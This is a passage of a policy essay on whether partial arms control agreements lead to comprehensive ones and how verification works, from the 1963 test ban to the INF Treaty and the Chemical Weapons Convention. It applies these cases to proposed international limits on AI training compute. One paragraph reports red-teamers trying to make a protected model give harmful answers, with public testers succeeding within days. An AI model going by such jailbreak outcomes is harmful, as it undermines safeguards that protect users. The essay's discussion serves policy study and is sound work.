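In November 2013, Iran agreed to an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, got rid of its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent and let inspectors visit its main enrichment plants daily. In return, it received limited sanctions relief worth about $7 billion over six months.

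Iran, the United States and its partners planned for a comprehensive deal in their interim nuclear agreement. They named the issues it would cover, aimed to finish it within a year, and said that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The interim agreement lasted only six months unless they renewed it. Critics in the United States feared that Iran would take the money and stall, but both sides still had a strong reason to continue, because most sanctions stayed in place and Iran kept its centrifuges.

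The negotiators missed their target and extended the interim deal, then reached the full agreement in July 2015. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The other governments lifted most nuclear sanctions. The full agreement came 20 months after the interim one, a much shorter gap than in the other three cases.

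Even the full agreement left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region, and some of its limits would expire after ten or fifteen years. Trump cited these omissions and expiry dates among his reasons for leaving it in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. A broader agreement might have been harder for Trump to reject, but Iran had refused to negotiate on its missiles, so insisting on including them might have prevented any agreement in 2015.

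Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In June 2026 the American and Iranian governments tried another interim deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, while nuclear talks continued, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Analysts cited in Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026) saw the same basic trade as before.

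This first step has not led to a second. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the agreement. By November the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile, and Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later. JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* reports that he also said the stockpile "cannot be decided in isolation". The 2013 and 2026 interim deals offered a similar exchange, so their different results probably owe more to the wars and the American withdrawal in 2018 than to the size of the first step.

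### What the four cases have in common

| Subject | First agreement | Larger agreement | Time between them | Where effort moved | Promise of a next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1963 | 1996, not in force | 33 years | Underground | General aim, no date |
| Strategic arms | 1972 | 1991, expired 2009 | 19 years | More warheads per missile | Duty to negotiate; five-year term |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 1972 | 1993, in force 1997 | Almost 21 years | No clear shift, but a secret Soviet programme | Duty to negotiate, no date |
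| Iran | 2013 | 2015, collapsed after 2018 | 20 months | Little before 2015 | One-year target; six-month term |

All four first agreements referred to a later one, so a promise to negotiate is not enough to produce one. Iran's interim deal also had a short term and deferred most of what each side wanted. SALT I had a fixed term too, but both governments were content to let the freeze continue, and New START expired without a replacement. An expiry date forces a decision, but governments may decide to do without an agreement.

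Iran's interim deal was also a temporary version of the bargain that followed. The test ban and SALT I each left out the activity governments most wanted to continue, and Britain separated biological weapons from the chemical ones that armies valued more. In these three cases, the second agreement was bound to be harder than the first. We would therefore expect a long wait even if the partial treaty had no effect on later talks, so pessimists cannot simply blame the treaty for the delay.

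Those who think partial agreements lead to larger ones face a similar problem, because the end of the Cold War seems to have set the timing of the larger treaties. Governments signed START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the comprehensive test ban within about five years of one another, although the partial treaties before them were up to nine years apart. The end of the Cold War also brought the CFE Treaty of 1990, which made deep cuts in conventional weapons after 16 years of talks had failed to produce even a partial agreement.

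Refusing partial agreements does not seem to keep up the pressure for a comprehensive one. The talks on fissile material have produced neither, though that is only one case, and a halt to production may be unusually hard to negotiate.

The Senate vote on the 1963 treaty offers some evidence of what would have happened to a comprehensive ban. Nineteen senators opposed the treaty even though it required no inspectors on American soil and let the United States go on testing underground. Another fifteen could have defeated it. A comprehensive ban would have brought in foreign inspectors, and McNamara could no longer have argued that the treaty favoured American weapons laboratories. Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on five inspections a year, the Senate might well have rejected the ban, and the superpowers would probably have continued testing in the atmosphere.

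## Whether a broader agreement is harder to verify

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because governments could not agree on inspections, which suggests that narrow agreements are easier to verify. A treaty covering tanks, aircraft and missiles requires inspections in more places than one covering missiles alone, and gives a government more places to cheat.

But a wider ban can also make checking simpler. Suppose a country secretly keeps ten missiles, and satellites or informers have an independent 5 percent chance of spotting each one in a given year. The chance that they spot at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a treaty bans the missile completely, one sighting proves a violation. If it allows 100, a sighting isn't enough, because the missile may be one of those permitted. To prove a violation, the other side would have to count 101 at once, or put a tag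 that nobody can copy on every permitted missile and then find one without a tag.

A complete ban makes cheating easier to prove, but it can also make cheating more dangerous, because a few hidden missiles matter most against a country that has kept nothing comparable. The 1962 dispute over retained arms is an example.

### What inspectors see besides weapons

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let the other side's inspectors go anywhere at any time because inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also learn where to aim an attack. They use this to explain why states pay for arms races when an agreed limit could give them the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation, that each state fears secret cheating, is incomplete because unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

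In their model, state A offers terms to state B, which can secretly try to build a weapon. A deal gives B better terms as long as A does not catch it cheating. The deal can last only if A is likely enough to detect cheating but does not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep its word.

This example of the first condition uses invented numbers and leaves out the small discount that the model applies to later rounds. Suppose an attempt costs B 1 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and that success would leave B 20 better off than being caught and punished. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. Suppose avoiding an arms race saves the two states 10, all of which A can offer B as a reward. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if it fails and A notices. If A notices a failed attempt with probability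 p, B's expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8p). B will comply if this loss is at least 3, which means p must be at least 12.5 percent.

If the weapon were worth 40 to B instead of 20, A would need to notice 62.5 percent of failed attempts. Suppose that any inspection catching more than 40 percent would also reveal enough for A to prefer attacking. The two states could then choose any level of inspection between 12.5 and 40 percent if the weapon were worth 20 to B, but no level would satisfy both if it were worth 40, even though both would be better off with a limit.

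The two states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if the only useful thing inspectors could learn was whether state B was cheating. But the model has no false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms are likely wherever a banned activity looks like a lawful one.

Widening an agreement can therefore narrow or widen the range of acceptable inspection, depending on what negotiators add.

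| Change to the agreement | Effect on the range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add activities that take place at secret sites | Narrower, because inspectors see more that a rival could use | Assembling nuclear warheads at military bases |
| Reduce a limit to zero when rivals keep nothing comparable | Narrower, because a few hidden weapons matter more | Complete nuclear disarmament |
| Ban lawful items that resemble the weapon | Wider, because inspectors have less to tell apart | All motor vehicles as well as tanks |
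| Ban production and testing as well as possession | Wider, because cheating is slower and easier to see | The INF Treaty |
| Cut the forces that could exploit what inspectors learn | Wider, because the secrets are worth less | Free inspection after general disarmament |

Coe and Vaynman compare the assembly of warheads, which a country can do quickly in a small building, with the production of fissile material, which needs a few large plants. They also suggest that governments between the world wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles. Nobody would then have had to distinguish a tractor from a tank, but farmers would have lost the use of tractors. They do not discuss the last two changes in the table, though both follow from their model. In the numerical example, if a ban on testing halved B's chance of success with the more valuable weapon, A would need to notice only about 22 percent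 of failed attempts, and a deal would be possible again.

### The evidence for the trade-off

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under United Nations inspection. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, and the security office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But that office also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request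 would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem the United States would have been satisfied and there would have been no war in 2003. That is doubtful because the American government wanted Saddam gone and might have kept up the pressure even after a clean inspection. The recordings are still good evidence that a government with no banned weapons can have a strong reason to refuse inspectors.

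The trade-off may also explain why the naval powers limited battleships in 1922 but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors to tell soldiers from reservists and bombers from airliners. Allied officials had done this in Germany after 1918, and Britain and France both thought the inspections had worked. But Britain would not accept the same inspections at home, because it had let its military stocks run down. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that a British promise of help was worth little.

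The Admiralty was too confident that it would detect any large excess in a ship's tonnage. Spies were better at counting battleships than at estimating their tonnage, and foreign governments failed to discover the true size of the *Yamato*, which Japan began building after it had left the treaty.

During the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the success of SALT I, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. They also cite a 1951 report in which the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets.

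According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how large the races were, but not how much spending better inspection could have prevented. A government that does not want a limit can also use espionage as an excuse. The private British and Iraqi records are more convincing than public complaints about spying, because nobody was trying to impress the other side. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) argues that we should ask why enemies negotiate at all before asking how they could verify a deal.

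### From 100 warheads to none

The INF negotiations of 1987 offer an unusually good comparison because the two sides planned inspections first for a limit and then for a complete ban. They had discussed a limit of 100 warheads each at Reykjavik. To enforce it, the United States wanted inspectors at the factories to follow missiles from production to deployment.

American officials argued that zero would be easier to verify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*. Edward Rowny, an American arms control adviser, recalled in an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China pressed the same argument on Soviet diplomats. Soviet missiles in Asia could hit both countries, so both would have wanted zero even if it had been harder to verify.

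In August 1987, the month after Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its plan for inspectors at the factories making them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, it did so because the factories would have to stop making the missiles anyway. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around, obviously," an American spokeswoman said.

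Secrecy was probably another reason. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviet side surprised Washington by accepting (National Security Archive, 2019). The Americans would then have had to admit Soviet inspectors to their own plants, and Coe and Vaynman report that Washington decided it could not accept the risk. Some people still wanted very strict checks. In *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Dewey (1987) argued that past Soviet violations made verification perhaps the most important part of the treaty.

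The final rules were still more intrusive than those of any earlier arms treaty between the superpowers. In *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter describes five main kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | What inspectors did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the declared numbers at each site | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy missiles and launchers | Until 1991 |
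| Close-out | Confirmed that a base had stopped its banned activities | Within 60 days of the planned closure |
| Short-notice | Looked for missiles at current and former bases | 20 a year for three years, 15 for five, then 10 for five |
| Portal monitoring | Watched the gates of one factory in each country | Up to 13 years |

Each side could therefore make 185 short-notice inspections. The inspecting side gave 16 hours' notice that a team was coming but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, but their escorts took any photographs. If the inspectors found a canister for a permitted missile, they could measure it from the outside and check it for radiation,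 but not open it.

Portal monitoring survived because the ban did not cover every similar missile. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the factory and checked what came out. They could weigh and measure large shipments and X-ray missile containers, but could visually examine a missile only eight times a year. Banning the SS-25 too would have removed the need for these checks, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up one of its main strategic weapons.

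Extending the treaty to shorter-range missiles that could serve as substitutes added bases to inspect and 957 Soviet missiles to destroy, but it also ended a dispute over the SS-23. The Soviet government said the SS-23 had a range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre minimum, but agreed to destroy all 239.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. The treaty made violations easy to prove, and a few hidden intermediate-range missiles would have changed little because both sides kept thousands of strategic warheads. General disarmament would also have made violations easy to prove, but even a small violation could have been decisive.

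A complete ban cannot explain why the Soviet government accepted the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo accounts in which Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The military secrets had not changed much, but Gorbachev was less worried about revealing them. This supports Jervis's view that changes inside the Soviet Union mattered more than clever treaty design.

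Whether the treaty banned a missile also still depended on the missile's range. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of deploying a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly more than 500 kilometres. Russia said its range was 480 kilometres. The missile's existence alone did not prove a violation, and the dispute led to the end of the treaty in 2019.

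### Chemical weapons

Civilian companies make and use many of the chemicals that go into poison gas, which was not true of SS-20 missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, therefore covers the chemical industry as well as armies. It bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, even one that is not on its lists. For inspection, it sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

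| Group | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, sulphur mustard | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |
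| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declarations and some inspections, generally above 200 tonnes a year |

Governments send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks them through regular visits. It also has a network of independent laboratories to analyse samples, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Coe and Vaynman suggest an international inspectorate as one remedy, since it can report whether a country is complying without passing on everything else it sees. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government may not trust such an inspectorate.

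The United States and the Soviet Union first tried some of this between themselves. In the Wyoming agreement of 1989, they promised to exchange data on their chemical weapons and test ways of verifying a ban, according to IDSA (2021), an Indian defence institute. In 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. That agreement never took effect, but by then the two countries, which had the largest stocks, had declared them to each other and accepted the idea of inspection.

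Chemical companies helped too. They feared losing trade secrets, so their representatives worked with diplomats on confidentiality rules and let governments hold trial inspections at their plants. American firms later lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, partly because its trade restrictions would have hurt them if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997.

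With so many plants to cover, the OPCW cannot watch the whole industry. It planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at plants in the last group, while roughly 5,000 industrial sites were open to inspection. If it chose sites at random, a plant that cheated for five years would have less than a one in five chance of being visited in that time. In practice, the OPCW visits the most dangerous plants more often.

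Members can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, although the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote. To protect secrets, the host can cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter. It has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to admit them to the site. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because accusers fear retaliation or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

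The Chemical Weapons Convention has done best with stocks that governments declared. India's National Authority CWC reports that eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it, the last in Kentucky in July 2023. The final deadline had been 2012. According to IDSA (2017), checking declarations and facilities took more than 85 percent of the OPCW's resources when the convention entered into force and less than half two decades later.

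Hidden stocks have been harder to find. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and chlorine again in 2018. Sarin has almost no lawful use, so finding it in a weapon is strong evidence of a violation. Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules because water companies and factories use it widely. The convention bans its use as a weapon, but finding a tank of it is almost no evidence of a violation.

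Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stock of chemical weapons. The next year, Britain accused it of using Novichok, a Soviet-era nerve agent, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, which Russia denied. Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. Because a few grams can kill, inspectors looking for such a weapon could have had to search almost any laboratory.

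The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors working under a broad treaty can verify the destruction of large declared stocks and still miss small hidden ones. Secret laboratories would have been just as hard to detect under a treaty covering fewer chemicals, and a government could have switched to a poison that the narrower treaty did not ban.

### Oversight in 128 treaties

Wan and colleagues looked at 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. For each agreement, they asked whether an independent body could check compliance, states only reported on themselves, members could only consult one another, or there was no oversight. Nearly 40 percent had none. States reached 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

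These figures came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and are not peer reviewed, so they are only a rough guide. Some of the classifications are also questionable. Wan and colleagues include SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, whereas Coe and Vaynman say each side monitored SALT I on its own. Americans and Soviets also inspected each other under the INF Treaty without an independent body.

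A treaty without formal oversight may not need it. Under the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could see what the other was doing. It would be more worrying if many of the unmonitored agreements resembled the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members could cheat in secret. Wan and colleagues expect military AI to pose a similar problem because developers can build it on civilian hardware.

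They conclude from the 1990s figure that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman would answer that good inspection makes trust unnecessary if it does not expose too much else. The timing fits both explanations, since the end of the Cold War made governments more trusting and less afraid of what inspectors might reveal.

The published figures do not separate broad agreements from narrow ones, so they cannot show which are harder to verify. A better test would record each agreement's scope along with its inspections. It would also have to include negotiations that failed over inspection, such as those on general disarmament, because a list of signed treaties leaves out the cases where verification was hardest.

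## Proposals for a comprehensive international agreement on AI

Most proposals for limiting advanced AI start with computer chips, because inspectors can count them, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. Researchers and campaigners wrote these proposals, not governments, so they show what a comprehensive agreement might have to contain but not whether any state would sign it.

### The MIRI draft

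The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers AI a serious threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025), contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The researchers want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until people know how to build such systems safely, possibly for decades.

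The main limit applies to training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. They would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the code against a list of permitted methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

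Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared, monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so clusters small enough to go unmonitored would be too slow to break the ban easily. Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell these chips to countries outside the agreement.

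Members would also ban some research, including work to make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or to design better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and join some organisations as resident auditors. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, whether or not it had joined the agreement, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

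Scher and colleagues also propose reaching this agreement in six stages. The American and Chinese governments would start with joint declarations, then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The whole agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the safety problems, and the sixth is for building superintelligence. Governments that signed the 1962 disarmament plans would have accepted the final stage at signing, but under this proposal they could stop after the third, so the path is a series of small steps followed by one large bundle.

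### A conditional treaty and a five-year limit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a treaty that would let companies continue large training runs unless examiners found the risk unacceptable. The examiners would mainly be AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would choose a training threshold and examine every model above it during development. If they judged a model too dangerous, its government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used.

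In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training and asks how they should loosen or end the cap.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audits above a threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A cap on training that rises in steps |
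| Limits on research | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides on changes | The United States and China | AI safety institutes | The parties, advised by a new organisation |
| Who must join | The United States and China, then everyone | At least the United States and China | NATO members and China |
| Duration | Unlimited | Not specified | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | Not specified | Four months |

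None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including START I and the Montreal Protocol, specified conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. Such conditions are hard to write for AI. In one trial he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had promised to lift the cap after the first result would have lifted it too soon.

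Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, the cap would end unless they extended it, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait for the cap to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue until both powers agree to relax them, which favours the more cautious government.

They also disagree about how easily members should be able to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took roughly that long, and members might have to respond to an outsider that was catching up. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would hardly accept those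 terms, so it would be more likely to cheat than to give notice.

### Why the MIRI researchers want a broad agreement

Scher and colleagues rely partly on the substitution argument. Developers can improve an AI with more computing power or better methods, so a limit on one leaves the other open. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

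If that trend continued for five years under a cap, training a model of a given ability would take only 1/243 of the computation. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do in three days what now takes them two years. Governments could compensate by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. A cap would probably also slow research, because researchers test new methods by training models. If research moved at half the pace, the same reduction would take ten years.

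Substitution is a stronger argument for a comprehensive agreement on AI than it was for one on warships. A navy that built cruisers instead of battleships got a weaker fleet, but a developer with better methods can build the same AI with fewer chips.

The other argument for a comprehensive agreement is that a lead gained by cheating may be decisive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, and that even a controllable one could give its owner unrivalled power. If so, a treaty covering only most countries and most chips would offer little lasting protection.

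This sets a standard that few arms treaties, if any, have met. The Soviet Union, for example, hid a huge biological weapons programme for two decades. The argument also matters less to people who expect AI to advance gradually, since an imperfect limit could still give them time to prepare. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

### Which parts depend on each other

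We can find out how much of the MIRI draft must be adopted as a bundle by asking whether each element would still work on its own. The table also includes a few measures from the conditional treaty.

| Element | Useful alone? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | No | Chip tracking and checks on use, or nobody could reliably detect a banned run |
| Register of existing chips | Partly | Tracking of new chips, or it soon goes out of date |
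| Tracking of new chips | Partly | A register of existing ones, which could also do banned training |
| Checks on how chips are used | No | The register, because inspectors need physical access |
| Ban on chip sales to non-members | Partly | Tracking, or smugglers can get around it |
| Limits on research | Partly | A cap on training, or developers can progress by using more chips |
| Inspection of suspected sites | No | A rule that someone might be breaking |
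| Sanctions and force | No | Evidence of a violation |
| Incident notification | Yes | Nothing else |
| Hotline between governments | Yes | Nothing else |
| Research on verification | Yes | Nothing else |
| Security audits of AI companies | Yes | Nothing else |

The smallest bundle that could work consists of the cap, the register, the tracking of new chips, the checks on their use and the ban on sales to non-members. It might hold for a year or two. A longer halt would also need the limits on research, because better methods would gradually make the cap less effective.

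Governments could leave the other elements out of the first agreement. Their intelligence agencies already look for hidden data centres, and governments can impose sanctions without a new treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement might not need to mention force explicitly.

Incident notification is useful even if governments agree on nothing else. Scholefield and colleagues want to require companies to report harm caused by AI, partly because the public may support limits only after seeing concrete harm. They present reporting as groundwork for a treaty, so it can start before one is signed.

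Governments could also split the bundle across several texts. Scher and colleagues expect "different aspects to likely be covered by different agreements", as happened with nuclear weapons, where separate treaties set up the IAEA, limited the spread of weapons and later cut the superpowers' arsenals. But governments concluded those treaties over 35 years, and each had some value without the next. The five parts of the AI bundle would have to start at about the same time. Governments could arrange this by ratifying separate texts on the same day, as the naval powers did in 1923.

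### Vetoes and membership

Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would have to agree to change the rules, which is much easier than reaching consensus among the 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament. But their amendments would bind every other member, so countries such as India and France would have to obey limits they had no power to change. They could fairly complain about this, as the "have nots" do about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council could admit more states, but each new one would also have a veto.

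The veto is a more serious problem for inspections. The Executive Council would need consensus to approve any inspection of a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a three-quarters vote to stop a challenge inspection. In a dispute between the two leading AI powers, the MIRI system would therefore depend heavily on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

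Under the conditional treaty, American and Chinese examiners might disagree about whether a model is too dangerous, and Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a way to settle such disagreements.

The MIRI draft could begin with two members, which avoids the comprehensive test ban's problem of needing ratification by 44 named countries. Other countries would still have to join fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

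Taiwan poses a special difficulty because its company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, which would help run the agreement, would have to tolerate a special role for Taiwan in it.

### What each side would gain

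The United States would give up its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. China might find it easier to buy AI chips, which American export controls have restricted, because members would normally approve sales to one another. The United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines. Other countries would get chips and AI services in return for accepting supervision, a trade much like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

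The main benefit would be safety, so a government's interest in the agreement depends on how dangerous it thinks the AI race is. The government more likely to win would need to see a higher risk before it preferred a halt. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing or halting is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. A government with a 60 percent chance of winning would prefer a halt only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 6 percent, while a rival with a 40 percent chance would prefer one above about 4 percent.

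Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade any government, and it would if governments accepted that estimate. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

### What inspectors would see

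Data centres hold company secrets, private records and sometimes military work. Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to protect this information. Inspectors could measure a building's power use and network traffic without reading its data. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent large training runs. Military sites could use more automatic checks and admit fewer foreigners.

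These measures only partly solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspectors also learn where to aim an attack. The agreement would gather large clusters at known addresses, share the register with both powers and authorise attacks on data centres that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that such sites are "easier to surveil and disable", but a government that feared an attack would see this as a reason to refuse the agreement. Other members would also have to accept that the technical body would pass everything it learned about them to Washington and Beijing.

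### Cheating, thresholds and civilian uses

Scher and colleagues think large data centres are easy to find because of their size, heat and power lines, but they are less confident about finding small ones. The table combines their judgements with the speed they assume for each chip. It also shows the time needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs.

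| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably low |

A violator with 1,000 hidden chips could break the cap in under two weeks but would need years to reach 100 times that limit. Small violations are therefore hard to prevent, while large ones are risky for the violator. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a register based on official sales would miss many chips.

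No one knows where an agreement should cap training compute. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should start with a low threshold and adjust it, because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under their proposal, the head of the technical body could change the threshold for 30 days in an emergency without waiting for the council.

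The conditional treaty uses its threshold only to select models for testing, so the exact number matters less. But it depends on tests that cannot yet show a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British institute acknowledged this limit in its own evaluations in 2024. A fixed cap is cruder, but inspectors could enforce it without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

The objection about civilian uses is harder to answer. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing AI services, and the technical body could exempt work on applications such as medicine and self-driving cars. But a better training method for a medical model might also improve a general one, so officials would face many difficult decisions about which research to allow.

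The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through their own work. If models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors will also need to know what the models are working on, and Scher and colleagues warn that checking this might become impossible. A bundled agreement may therefore need to include more provisions if governments wait.

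Some critics fear that this much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the current AI race is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, whereas the monitoring would start immediately.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

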